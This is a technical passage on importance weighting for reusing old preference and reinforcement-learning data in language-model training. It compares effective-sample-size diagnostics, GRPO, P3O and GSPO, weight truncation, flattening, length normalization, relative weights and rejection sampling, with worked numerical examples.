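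Under $\pi$, the log of the average weight is at least as large as the average log weight, by Jensen's inequality. The average weight equals $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$, and the average log weight is the KL divergence. So the variance rule never requires fewer examples than the KL rule, and in the normal model its exponent is exactly twice as large. Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the gap with coin tosses. If $\mu$ tosses a fair coin 100 times and $\pi$ tosses a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, their formulas give about 3,700 samples by the KL rule and 2.8 million by the variance rule.

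The two rules differ because they treat very rare events differently. For the 500-token pairs, the log pair weight under $\mu$ has mean −5 and standard deviation 3.2. Half the pairs that $\pi$ would generate have log weights above 5, as do about one in 1,300 pairs from $\mu$, so a dataset of 63,000 pairs contains dozens of them. But the second moment comes mostly from pairs with log weights around 15, which lie 6.3 standard deviations above the mean. About one pair in eight billion from $\mu$ is that extreme.

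Almost no dataset of 63,000 pairs contains such a pair. If one did, that pair would have a weight of about 3 million and would dominate all the others. The variance averages the squared error over every dataset that $\mu$ could have produced, including the very few with a pair like this. So the figure of "about 3" is correct as a statement about variance but too pessimistic for a typical dataset. In the normal model, the weights in a typical set of 63,000 pairs average about 0.9 instead of 1, and the formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ gives around 80.

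But 148 pairs aren't enough either. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that Chatterjee and Diaconis proved something more precise than the threshold in their abstract. Write $L$ for the KL divergence and $n = e^{L+t}$ for the number of examples. The average error in estimating a quantity $f$ is then at most

$$\|f\|\left(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P_\pi\big(\log w > L + t/2\big)}\right),$$

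where $\|f\|$ is the root mean square of $f$ under $\pi$. The second term is small only if $t$ is large compared with the spread of the log weight. For 500-token pairs the spread is 3.2 nats, so a margin of two standard deviations raises the requirement from 148 pairs to about 83,000. With 63,000 pairs the expression in brackets comes to 1.04, which guarantees nothing. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that they made no attempt at sharp error bounds, so the real error may be much smaller.

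Their result for datasets that are too small is more worrying, and it also applies to self-normalization, which means dividing the weights by their sum. Suppose the KL divergence is 10 nats per completion, which the normal model with $s = 0.1$ reaches at 2,000 tokens. The divergence per pair is then 20 nats, so the threshold is $e^{20}$, or 485 million pairs. Among the pairs that $\pi$ would write, 24% have a log weight below 15.5. In a dataset of 63,000 pairs from $\mu$, there is a chance of about 99% that every pair has a log weight below 15.5. Dividing by the sum can't supply the missing pairs with larger weights, which make up the other 76% of $\pi$'s output, so the reweighted loss reflects only an unrepresentative part of that output.

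### Checking the weights of an actual dataset

Chatterjee and Diaconis doubt that practitioners can use their threshold directly, because it requires the KL divergence under the target. This divergence is easier to estimate for language models than in most cases, because a developer can sample new completions from $\pi$ and average $\ell$ without collecting new labels.

The usual alternative is to compute $n_{\text{eff}}$ from the weights in the dataset. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes a version that corresponds to the KL rule. With $p_i$ for the $i$-th weight divided by the sum of all weights, it is

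$$n_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{n}{\exp\big(\sum_i p_i\log(n p_i)\big)}.$$

It also ranges from 1 to $n$ but penalizes the largest weights less. In the normal model, its large-sample value for 63,000 pairs of 500 tokens is about 420, compared with 3 for the standard formula.

Both formulas use only the weights in the dataset, so both can give reassuring values when the largest weights are missing. In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, $\mu$ samples uniformly from a million completions, while $\pi$ produces one of them about half the time and otherwise samples uniformly from the rest. The ordinary completions have weights of 0.5 and the special one has a weight of about 500,000. A sample of 63,000 completions from $\mu$ has a 94% chance of missing the special one. All the weights are then equal and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the full 63,000, even though the sample lacks the completion that $\pi$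 produces about half the time.

The problem is visible here in the average weight, which is 0.5 when it should be one. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change $n_{\text{eff}}$, so a developer needs to check the average separately. This check requires exact probabilities from both models, because errors in a fitted $\hat\mu$ or a classifier can also move the average away from one.

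Estimating the variance from the data has the same weakness. In the coin example, Chatterjee and Diaconis drew up to a million samples and estimated the standard deviation of the result as they went. The estimate stayed fairly small even where the true error was large. They also prove that such a test fails in general: for any tolerance, there is a sample size, depending only on the tolerance, by which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below the tolerance at some point, however far apart the two distributions are. For a tolerance of 0.1, their upper bound on that size is about $2\times10^{303}$, so the proof establishes the failure only in principle. It doesn't cover self-normalized statistics such as $n_{\text{eff}}$, although they suspect that these have similar problems.

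Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples and trusting the result only if that average is small, say below 0.01. A typical dataset of 63,000 pairs at 500 tokens would fail, since its heaviest pair holds about 8% of the total weight. As they acknowledge, this check also misses the problem in the example with a million completions, because equal weights give the smallest possible share.

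### The shape of the tail

A developer can also look at how fast the large weights thin out and extrapolate to the ones the sample missed. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) introduced a diagnostic based on this idea in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (revised journal version: Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024). They fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for the upper tails of data, to the largest $\min(S/5,\, 3\sqrt{S})$ of $S$ weights, which is about 750 out of 63,000.

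The fitted shape parameter, $\hat k$, describes how heavy the tail is. When the true $k$ is below 1/2, the weights have a finite variance. From 1/2 up to 1 the variance is infinite but the mean exists, and at 1 or above neither does. From theory and simulations, Vehtari and colleagues derive practical advice:

- Below about 1/3, plain importance sampling is very stable.
- As $k$ approaches 1/2, the error of the plain estimate grows markedly.
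- Between 0.5 and 0.7, estimates can still be useful if the developer replaces the largest weights with smoothed ones.
- Above 0.7, convergence is too slow to be practical, and software should warn the user.

For language models, $\hat k$ describes the part of the tail that a dataset of realistic size reaches, where the weights can behave as if their variance were infinite even though all their moments are finite. The moments are finite under the normal model. They are also finite whenever $\mu$ gives every completion positive probability, because a finite vocabulary and a length limit allow only finitely many completions. For 63,000 pairs and $s = 0.1$, a rough calculation from the normal model gives a $\hat k$ of about 0.4 at 100 tokens and between 0.9 and 1 at 500 tokens. By the thresholds above, the weights would be usable with some caution for the short pairs but not for the long ones.

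Vehtari and colleagues recommend a second fit to the weight multiplied by the quantity of interest, which for a reward model is the loss on the pair. The second fit matters if the reward model does worst on the heavily weighted pairs, which is plausible because those pairs are least like most of its training data.

Extrapolating from the tail works only if the unsampled part follows the same pattern as the sampled part. In the example with a million completions, the sampled weights are all equal, so there is no tail to fit. Something similar could happen if the new model had learned a stock opening that the old model almost never produced. The old data would then give no indication of how much weight answers with that opening should get.

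### Effective sample size as a control during training

Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, compute an effective sample size continuously during reinforcement learning and use it to adjust the training. Their method, P3O, takes the ratio $\rho_t$ of every token in a batch and computes

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{(\text{mean of }\rho_t)^2}{\text{mean of }\rho_t^2},$$

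which is a share between 0 and 1. P3O caps each token's weight at this share. It also adds a penalty for moving away from the behaviour policy, with a strength of one minus the share. If all the ratios are one, the cap and the penalty have no effect. If a few tokens have very large ratios, the cap drops and the penalty grows.

This share can be much higher than the usable share of whole completions. It averages over tokens instead of multiplying their ratios, so length alone doesn't lower it, as Fakoor and colleagues point out. With $s = 0.1$, it is about 0.99 at any length. Raising it to the power 500 gives the usable share of 500-token completions, which is 0.7%. For pairs, the power is 1,000. A dashboard can therefore show 99% even when a preference dataset's 63,000 pairs are worth about 3.

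Fakoor and colleagues trained language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a reward of one for a correct answer and zero otherwise. They compared P3O with GRPO, a common method that clips each token's ratio to a fixed range around one. In one experiment, no data were stale, and only small discrepancies between the sampling and training programs moved the ratios away from one. On a 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO's average reward over the last five steps was 0.196, 0.467 or 0.514, depending on the width of the range. P3O, which doesn't require choosing a range, reached 0.510. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the four runs differed little, ending between 0.241 and 0.268.

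GRPO and P3O differed most when completions were generated in FP8, an 8-bit number format, while training used BF16. On an 8-billion-parameter model, both peaked at a reward of about 0.55 at step 16. GRPO's reward then fell and stayed below 0.1 from step 27 onwards, while P3O's stayed above 0.49 through step 35. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model got 7.7% right before this training. After 30 iterations, it got 17.3% right with P3O and 0.2% with GRPO. Neither method collapsed on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

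It is less clear that measuring the effective sample size is what helped. Fakoor and colleagues ran each configuration once, and they report rewards and benchmark scores but not the shares that P3O computed during training. In the FP8 experiment they didn't test a fixed cap, which might have prevented the collapse just as well. They came closer to that comparison when they trained on completions up to ten policy versions old, because GRPO's update in that run amounted to a fixed cap of five on each token's ratio. GRPO led in the middle of the run, but P3O finished ahead, 0.607 to 0.510.

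In their temperature experiment, they sampled completions at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2, but the ratios were wrong because the software recorded the log probabilities before applying the temperature. The effective sample size therefore didn't reflect the shift. At 0.6, both GRPO and P3O collapsed. At 1.2, GRPO collapsed on the 4-billion-parameter model and P3O didn't, but P3O can't have succeeded by measuring the shift, because its ratios left it out.

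Even with correct ratios, a batch may contain none of the rare tokens with large ratios, and its effective sample size can then be much higher than the true value. Fakoor and colleagues therefore use the effective sample size, as a share of the batch, to set the cap and the penalty, and warn that a high value does not guarantee that the two policies are close.

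## Truncating, flattening and length-normalizing the weights

Developers who can't use the raw weights usually replace each one with a function of it that varies less. Here $W$ is the weight of a completion or a pair, and $V$ is the variance of $\log W$ under $\mu$. In the normal model with $s = 0.1$, a pair of 500-token completions has $V = 10$.

The effect of replacing $W$ with some $f(W)$ follows from an identity that Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state in *VESPO*, a paper on reinforcement learning from outdated completions. For any quantity $g$,

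$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[f(W)\,g] = Z\,\mathbb{E}_Q[g], \qquad Q = \frac{\mu\,f(W)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_\mu[f(W)].$$

Up to the constant $Z$, the new weights turn an average over $\mu$ into an average over another distribution, $Q$, which is $\pi$ when $f(W) = W$ and $\mu$ when $f$ is constant. Choosing $f$ therefore means choosing the distribution for which the loss will be correct. The bias comes from the gap between $Q$ and $\pi$. The variance depends on how unequal the new weights are, and the usable share of the sample is now $\mathbb{E}_\mu[f(W)]^2/\mathbb{E}_\mu[f(W)^2]$.

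### Truncation

Truncation replaces every weight above a cap $C$ with $C$, so $f(W) = \min(W, C)$ and $Q$ is proportional to the smaller of $\pi$ and $C\mu$. The resulting error in the average of a loss $L$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\min(W,C)\,L] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[L] = -\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(W-C)_+\,L\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(1-C/W)_+\,L\big],$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ sets negative values to zero. A pair whose weight exceeds the cap keeps only $C/W$ of its contribution. If the loss is never negative, the truncated average can only be too low.

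With $V = 10$, the log weight of pairs sampled from $\pi$ has mean 5 and standard deviation 3.2. The logarithm of 5 is 1.6, which is 1.07 standard deviations below that mean, so a cap of 5 lowers the weights of about 86% of these pairs. A developer inspecting the dataset would hardly notice the effect, because only 1.8% of the pairs from $\mu$ have weights above 5.

Higher caps give less bias and more variance:

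| Cap | Share of $\pi$'s pairs above the cap | Total weight left | Usable share | What 63,000 pairs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 23% | 7.7% | 4,800 |
| 100 | 55% | 57% | 1.4% | 890 |
| 3,500 | 16% | 90% | 0.15% | 95 |
| none | 0% | 100% | 0.0045% | 3 |

The last two columns give the precision of an estimate for $Q$. An estimate for $\pi$ also has the bias, which more data can't reduce.

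Suppose a reward model misorders 10% of the pairs with weights below 5 and 40% of those above. Its error rate is 11% on the old data and 36% on pairs from $\pi$. Capping the weights at 5 gives an estimate of only 5% for the error rate on $\pi$, which is further from the truth than the unweighted 11%, because the cap removes 77% of the total weight. Dividing by the remaining weight raises the estimate to 22%. In training, the lost weight only reduces the step size, but the mix of pairs is still wrong. Pairs with original weights above 5 make up 39% of the reweighted data, compared with 86% of pairs from $\pi$.

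Capping the weights at 1 lowers their average under $\mu$ from 1 by the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Wu and Xu note that the average of $|W-1|$ under $\mu$ is twice this distance. Because the weights average 1, half of that comes from weights above 1, and the cap removes this half. For the 500-token pairs the distance is 0.89, so 11% of the total weight remains.

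No fixed cap $C$ suits all completion lengths. To leave the weights of half of $\pi$'s pairs untruncated, $C$ must be $e^{V/2}$, which is 148 for $V = 10$ and about $5\times10^{21}$ for $V = 100$.

Han and Hu also list clipping, which forces weights into a range around one, raising small weights as well as reducing large ones. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2 and $V = 10$, 93% of the old pairs would get a weight of 0.8 and 5% a weight of 1.2. This would remove nearly all of the correction, because most of the old pairs should have weights close to zero.

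Han and Hu describe how changing the weights in reinforcement learning can make the update depend on a constant added to every reward, which it shouldn't. With exact weights, the constant has no effect on average, because the gradient of $\log\pi$ averages zero under $\pi$. Under $Q$, this gradient generally has a non-zero average. Subtracting the mean reward of a group of completions for the same prompt fixes the problem when the weights apply to whole completions. Bradley–Terry losses don't have the problem because they use only differences in reward.

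### Self-normalization

Self-normalization divides the weighted sum of the losses by the sum of the weights. It keeps an estimated error rate between 0 and 100%, and it removes any constant error in the weights. It also introduces a bias, because the same random weights appear in the numerator and the denominator. For a large sample of $n$ pairs, the bias is approximately

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[W^2\,(L - \mathbb{E}_\pi[L])\big].$$

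The bias from normalizing weights within a batch shrinks as $n$ grows, but it can be large in a small batch. If each batch contains one pair, the normalized weight is always 1, so the average over many batches is the unweighted average.

In the toy case with three answers about cats, the reward model that misorders medium–long pairs has an error rate of 12% under $\mu$ and 30% under $\pi$. Self-normalized estimates of the error rate under $\pi$ average 12% with one pair per batch, 18.5% with two and almost 30% with 100. Normalizing within small training batches therefore biases the estimate, and using more batches does not remove this bias. Normalizing over the whole dataset avoids most of it.

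Dividing the weights by their sum leaves the ratio between any two of them unchanged, so one preference pair can still dominate the batch. In the normal model with $V = 10$, the heaviest pair in a batch of 64 typically has more than half of the batch's weight, with or without normalization.

### Flattening

Flattening raises each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. A pair with a weight of 10,000 counts 100 times as much as a pair with a weight of 1 if $\eta = 0.5$, and 2.5 times as much if $\eta = 0.1$. Flattening preserves the order of the weights, whereas truncation makes all weights above the cap equal.

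Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026), in *ReSPO*, derive flattening as a compromise between staying close to the data and moving towards the target. They look for the $Q$ that minimizes

$$(1-\eta)\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\mu) + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi).$$

Up to a constant, the solution is the geometric mixture $\mu^{1-\eta}\pi^{\eta}$. Dividing it by $\mu$ gives the weight $W^\eta$.

In the normal model, the full weight moves the mean of $\log W$ up by $V$, from $-V/2$ to $+V/2$. The flattened weight moves it up by only $\eta V$, so flattening corrects a fraction $\eta$ of the shift. The formula for the average of $e^\ell$ also gives the moments of the flattened weights:

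$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[W^\eta]^2}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[W^{2\eta}]} = \frac{e^{-\eta V+\eta^2V}}{e^{-\eta V+2\eta^2V}} = e^{-\eta^2V}.$$

The correction falls in proportion to $\eta$, while the exponent that determines the loss of data falls with its square. The table shows what this means for pairs of 500-token completions ($V = 10$) and of 5,000-token completions ($V = 100$), again with $s = 0.1$:

| $\eta$ | Shift corrected | Mean log weight, $V=10$ | Usable share, $V=10$ | Mean log weight, $V=100$ | Usable share, $V=100$ |
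|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 0.0045% | 50 | $4\times10^{-42}$% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 8.2% | 0 | $1.4\times10^{-9}$% |
| 0.1 | 10% | −4 | 90% | −40 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 1% | −4.9 | 99.9% | −49 | 99% |

For the shorter completions, an exponent of 0.5 moves the data halfway to the target and reduces the effective sample size from 63,000 pairs to about 5,200. For the longer ones, the same exponent reduces it to almost nothing. An exponent of 0.01 preserves nearly all of the effective sample size in both cases, but the loss is almost the same as without weights.

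A developer who wants to keep half of the sample can solve $e^{-\eta^2V} = 0.5$, which gives $\eta = 0.83/\sqrt{V}$. The exponent is then 0.26 for $V = 10$ and 0.083 for $V = 100$. Since $V$ grows in proportion to length, this exponent is inversely proportional to the square root of the length.

Flattening with $\eta = 0.5$ and truncation at 5 keep about the same share of the 500-token pairs, so they make a fair comparison. The KL divergence from $\pi$ is 5 nats per pair to $\mu$, $(1-\eta)^2V/2 = 1.25$ nats to the flattened $Q$, and about 2.2 nats to the truncated $Q$. Flattening does better by this measure because it still distinguishes between a weight of 10 and a weight of 1,000. However, the normal model favors flattening, and flattened weights have no upper bound. If $\pi$ had learned a stock opening that made some old completions a million times more likely, those completions would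 still get a weight of 1,000 at $\eta = 0.5$.

### Suppressing the largest weights

Shen and colleagues add a term that makes the weight fall again once $W$ becomes large:

$$f(W) = W^{c_1}\,e^{c_2(1-W)}.$$

They derive this form by looking for a $Q$ that stays close to $\mu$, favors completions with high weights, and keeps the average of $W$ under $Q$ below a limit. In their experiments, $c_1$ is 2 and $c_2$ is 3 for completions with above-average rewards, while $c_1$ is 3 and $c_2$ is 2 for the rest.

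With these settings, $Q$ is far from $\pi$ unless the two policies are close. For an above-average completion, $f$ is 1 at $W = 1$, about 0.2 at $W = 2$ and about 0.00015 at $W = 5$, so the completions that $\pi$ generates much more often than $\mu$ contribute almost nothing. This function would remove the pairs most typical of the new model from an old preference dataset. It suits reinforcement learning better, because there the policy changes a little at a time and new completions keep arriving.

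Shen and colleagues trained models on maths problems and split each batch of completions into eight updates, so later updates used outdated completions. The largest was a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which runs only part of its network for each token. It averaged 70.0% on four sets of maths problems with their method and 57.0% with GRPO. With 64 updates per batch, the averages fell to 61.8% and 48.6%. Their method beat GRPO by only 1.5 percentage points on a 3-billion-parameter model with eight updates. For each method, they chose the checkpoint with the best average accuracy, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

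*ReSPO* changes the function differently, giving a positive weight to correct answers that the policy has almost stopped writing, even when $W$ is close to zero. Chen, Ban and Hsieh want the policy to relearn these answers. In six settings on two models, their method reached a higher training score late in the run than every clipping method they tested, and it beat Shen and colleagues' method in five. An accurate estimate for $\pi$ would give these answers almost no weight, so the result is evidence about what helps a policy learn, not about how well the weights correct a distribution shift.

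### Length normalization

Length normalization takes the $T$-th root of a completion's weight, where $T$ is its number of tokens:

$$w^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right).$$

Length normalization replaces the completion's likelihood ratio with the geometric mean of its token ratios, which is the same as flattening with $\eta = 1/T$. In the normal model with $s = 0.1$, normalizing the weights of 500-token completions corrects only 0.2% of the shift and keeps more than 99.99% of the effective sample size. An exponent of about 0.37, nearly 200 times larger, would still keep half of it. Length normalization therefore gives up far more of the correction than is needed to control the variance. The ratio between the two exponents grows with length, because $\eta$ falls as $1/T$ under length normalization but only as $1/\sqrt{T}$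 when the effective sample size is held fixed.

The toy answers show the effect even at short lengths. If each word counts as one token, length normalization changes their weights from 0.4, 1 and 2.5 to 0.91, 1 and 1.005. The correct average length is 117 words. Flattening with $\eta = 0.5$ raises the estimate from 60 words to 87, but length normalization raises it only to 62.

The exponent also varies between completions. Shen and colleagues point out that two completions with the same average log ratio per token get the same normalized weight regardless of length. If that average is 0.01, the true weight is 2.7 at 100 tokens and about 22,000 at 1,000 tokens, but the normalized weight is 1.01 in both cases. Normalization therefore removes almost all of the correction for length, which matters when a new model differs from the old one mainly in writing longer answers.

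Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, prove that the normalized ratios bunch together as completions get longer. They assume that the token terms are independent and that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the log of the normalized ratio then lies within

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{T}}$$

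of its mean. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and 95% coverage, this distance is 0.012 at 500 tokens and 0.0038 at 5,000.

The theorem is consistent with the flattening calculation. In the normal model, the normalized weights of 500-token completions are about 0.995, give or take 0.0045. They approach $e^{-s^2/2}$ rather than one, but a constant factor doesn't change a weighted average. The correction also nearly vanishes when the token ratios are heavy-tailed. If one token makes a 500-token completion 500 times likelier under $\pi$, the completion's normalized weight rises by only 1.2%.

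### GSPO and its clipping range

The best-known use of the normalized ratio is Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a reinforcement-learning method that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025. As Cai and colleagues describe it, the old policy writes a group of completions for each prompt. Each completion's advantage, $A$, is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With $r = w^{1/T}$, training then maximizes the average of

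$$\min\big(r A,\; \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big).$$

A good answer stops contributing to the update once $r$ rises above the range, and a bad answer stops once $r$ falls below it. Cai and colleagues give GSPO's range as extending from 0.0003 below one to 0.0004 above it, compared with about 0.2 on either side for GRPO's single-token ratios.

They consider this difference consistent with their theorem, but the square-root law explains only part of it. Dividing 0.2 by $\sqrt{5000}$ gives 0.0028, which is seven times GSPO's upper margin.

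The range is also less strict than it looks. Raising its ends to the power 5,000 gives the limits for a 5,000-token completion, which can become 7.4 times as likely as before or fall to 22% of its old probability without leaving the range. For a 1,000-token completion, the limits are 1.5 times and 74%.

Most old preference data would fall outside this range. With $s = 0.1$ and 500 tokens, only about 3% of completions have a normalized ratio between 0.9997 and 1.0004. GSPO's settings are meant for old and new policies that are much closer together than this.

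*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calls the normalized ratio a biased importance-sampling correction. Defenders of the ratio mostly accept this. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) applies the geometric mean to segments of an answer and presents this as giving up exactness for lower variance and more stable training. Its argument that the bias stays small depends on small updates. If no token's log ratio exceeds $\epsilon$ in absolute value, the geometric mean stays within a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$ of one, but the true ratio of a segment with $L$ tokens can reach $e^{L\epsilon}$, which is $e^{50}$ for 500 tokens and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

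A better defence is that GSPO needs a stable measure of how far the policy has moved on each answer. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a ratio for the whole response measures its distance from the current policy, which makes it an intuitive basis for clipping. *SPS* (2026) likewise says that clipping is meant to exclude responses that the two policies treat too differently. Normalization makes sense for this purpose. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training search agents with GSPO, explains that normalization puts responses of different lengths on a comparable scale, so one clipping range can serve them all.

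*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this explanation on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model by training GSPO with and without the normalized weights, keeping the clipping in both versions. The two learning curves mostly overlapped. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, but it fits the arithmetic, because removing weights this close to one hardly changes anything.

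GSPO can nevertheless train better than GRPO. Cai and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 35.1% with GSPO and 27.7% with GRPO on four maths competitions, although both eventually collapsed during training. If the weights contribute little, the advantage probably comes from which whole responses GSPO leaves out.

Shen and colleagues reach a more negative conclusion about normalization. When they replaced $w$ with $w^{1/T}$ in their own function, training collapsed after about 350 steps, while the version without normalization stayed stable. They attribute the collapse to long answers dominating the updates and making later answers longer still. Another possible explanation is that their function suppresses outdated completions only when the ratio is far from one. If $w^{1/T}$ stays within 1% of one, the function also stays within about 1% of one, so normalization switches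 the suppression off. GSPO avoids this problem by using a range narrow enough for normalized ratios.

GSPO uses its ratio for repeated updates, which training on a fixed preference dataset doesn't involve. With a fixed dataset, multiplying each loss by a length-normalized weight is nearly the same as leaving it unweighted. The normalized ratio could still help a developer decide which old completions to mask.

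### Relative weights and defensive mixtures

Another way to limit the weights is to add some of the target policy to the denominator:

$$r_\alpha = \frac{\pi}{\alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\pi} = \frac{W}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)W}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

*Meta-Learning for Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2021) describes this relative ratio as a smoothed and bounded extension of the ordinary one. The denominator is at least $(1-\alpha)\pi$, so the weight can't exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. The weight is close to $W/\alpha$ when $W$ is small and levels off near the bound when $W$ is large, much like truncation but with a smooth transition. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the bound is 5. An ordinary weight of 5 becomes 2.8, and one of 1,000 becomes 4.98.

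The relative weight is biased on data from $\mu$. It makes $Q$ proportional to a weighted harmonic mean of $\mu$ and $\pi$, whereas flattening gives a geometric mean. With $V = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, about 17% of the pairs remain usable, and the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $Q$ is 2.7 nats. Flattening with an exponent of 0.42 would keep the same share and lower the divergence to 1.7 nats, but it would not bound the weights.

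Relative weights are easier to estimate than ordinary weights when nobody recorded the behaviour policy's probabilities. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) fits them directly by least squares, using only samples from the two distributions. A classifier that separates the two policies' completions also works. If a share $1-\alpha$ of its training examples comes from $\pi$, the relative weight is $c/(1-\alpha)$, or $2c$ with equal shares. Unlike the ordinary weight, $c/(1-c)$, the relative weight stays bounded as $c$ approaches one, but it is just as unreliable when $c$ is close to zero.

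The bias disappears if the data come from the mixture in the denominator. Suppose a share $1-\alpha$ of the comparisons are new ones between completions from $\pi$, and the rest are old ones from $\mu$. Then $r_\alpha$, computed from the probabilities of whole pairs, is the exact importance weight for the combined dataset. Statisticians call this sampling scheme a *defensive mixture* because the samples from the target limit the weights.

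For example, a developer could add 7,000 new comparisons to 63,000 old ones, which makes $1-\alpha$ equal to 0.1 and limits the weights to 10. With $V = 10$, the combined dataset is equivalent to about 9,000 comparisons from $\pi$, so the old data add the equivalent of roughly 2,000 new comparisons. With full weights and no new data, the old data would be equivalent to only about 3. The new comparisons cover the pairs that $\mu$ rarely produced, so the old ones no longer need very large weights to represent them.

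The table below compares the options for pairs of 500-token completions from $\mu$, using the normal model with $V = 10$. The KL divergence from $\pi$ to $Q$ measures the bias, and the usable share indicates the variance. Without weighting, the divergence is 5 nats and the usable share is 100%.

| Weight | Upper bound | Bias (nats from $\pi$ to $Q$) | Usable share | Tuning parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
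| Full, $W$ | none | 0 | 0.0045% | none |
| Truncated, $C=5$ | $C$ | 2.2 | 7.7% | $C$ |
| Self-normalized | 1, as a share of the total | 0 in large samples, towards $\mu$ in small batches | 0.0045% | none, but batch size matters |
| Flattened, $\eta=0.5$ | none | 1.25 | 8.2% | $\eta$ |
| Length-normalized | none, but close to 1 in practice | 4.98 | over 99.99% | none (GSPO adds a clipping range) |
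| Relative, $\alpha=0.5$ | $1/(1-\alpha)$ | 2.7, or 0 if the data come from the mixture | 17% | $\alpha$ |

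## Filtering completions instead of weighting them

A developer can drop an old comparison instead of giving it a small weight. Each remaining comparison then counts once, so no single pair dominates a training step, and the training code doesn't need to change. But filtering discards data, and most practical filters remove some kinds of completion far more often than others.

### Exact rejection sampling

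The standard filter is rejection sampling, which Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, trace to John von Neumann in 1951. Suppose no pair weight $W$ can exceed a bound $M$. For each old comparison, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the comparison if the number is below $W/M$. Write $\mu(z)$ and $\pi(z)$ for the probabilities that the two policies produce the pair $z$. The chance that $\mu$ produces $z$ and the filter keeps it is

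$$\mu(z)\cdot\frac{W(z)}{M} = \frac{\pi(z)}{M}.$$

The factor $1/M$ is the same for every pair, so the kept pairs follow $\pi$ exactly. Summing over all pairs gives an expected kept share of $1/M$.

In the toy case with three answers about cats, the largest pair weight is 6.25, so the filter keeps 16 of 100 comparisons on average. Weighting the same 100 comparisons gives an effective sample size of 38. Rejection can't give a larger effective sample size than weighting, because $\mathbb{E}_\mu[W^2]$ equals the average of $W$ under $\pi$, which is at most the largest weight $M$. The usable share under weighting is therefore at least $1/M$, which is the share the filter keeps on average.

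For real completions $M$ is enormous. In the example where every token ratio is 1.1 or 0.9, a pair of 500-token completions can have a weight of up to $1.1^{1000}$, so exact rejection avoids high-variance weights only by discarding nearly all the data, keeping one pair in about $2.5\times10^{41}$. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jackpot* that even a single token's ratio can have a very large bound, because a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens nearly always contains rare ones to which two models assign very different probabilities.

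A developer might use the largest weight in the dataset as $M$. In the normal model with $V = 10$, the largest of 63,000 pair weights is typically around 4,500, and the filter then keeps about a dozen pairs. Those pairs also can't represent the 14% of $\pi$'s pairs that have weights above that maximum.

Block and Polyanskiy studied how many samples from $\mu$ are needed to select one whose distribution is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of $\pi$. If only the KL divergence is known, the number needed in the worst case grows roughly like $\exp(\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon)$, and they prove that no selection rule can do essentially better. With 5 nats per pair and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the exponent is 50. Their method rejects every sample whose likelihood ratio exceeds a chosen bound and applies ordinary rejection sampling to the rest. The normal model requires far fewer samples than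 the worst case. Under it, a bound of about 8,500 excludes 10% of $\pi$'s pairs, and 63,000 old pairs yield about seven accepted ones.

### Choosing how much to keep

A developer who accepts some bias can decide in advance how much data to keep, then keep each pair with probability $\min(1, W/C)$, where $C$ is much smaller than $M$. Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, prove that no other rule keeping the same share of the data produces a distribution closer to the target. The result holds for KL divergence, total variation and every other f-divergence.

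The kept pairs follow the same distribution that truncating the weights at $C$ produces, so the two methods have the same bias and differ only in how much data remains. For 63,000 pairs with $V = 10$:

| $C$ | Pairs the filter keeps | Worth of the dataset with truncated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,900 | 4,800 |
| 100 | 360 | 890 |
| 3,500 | 16 | 95 |

Verine and colleagues also show that, in general, if the filter keeps one pair in $K$, it removes at least a fraction $(K-1)/M$ of the original divergence. When $M$ is near $10^{41}$, this bound guarantees almost no improvement, although the actual improvement can be large.

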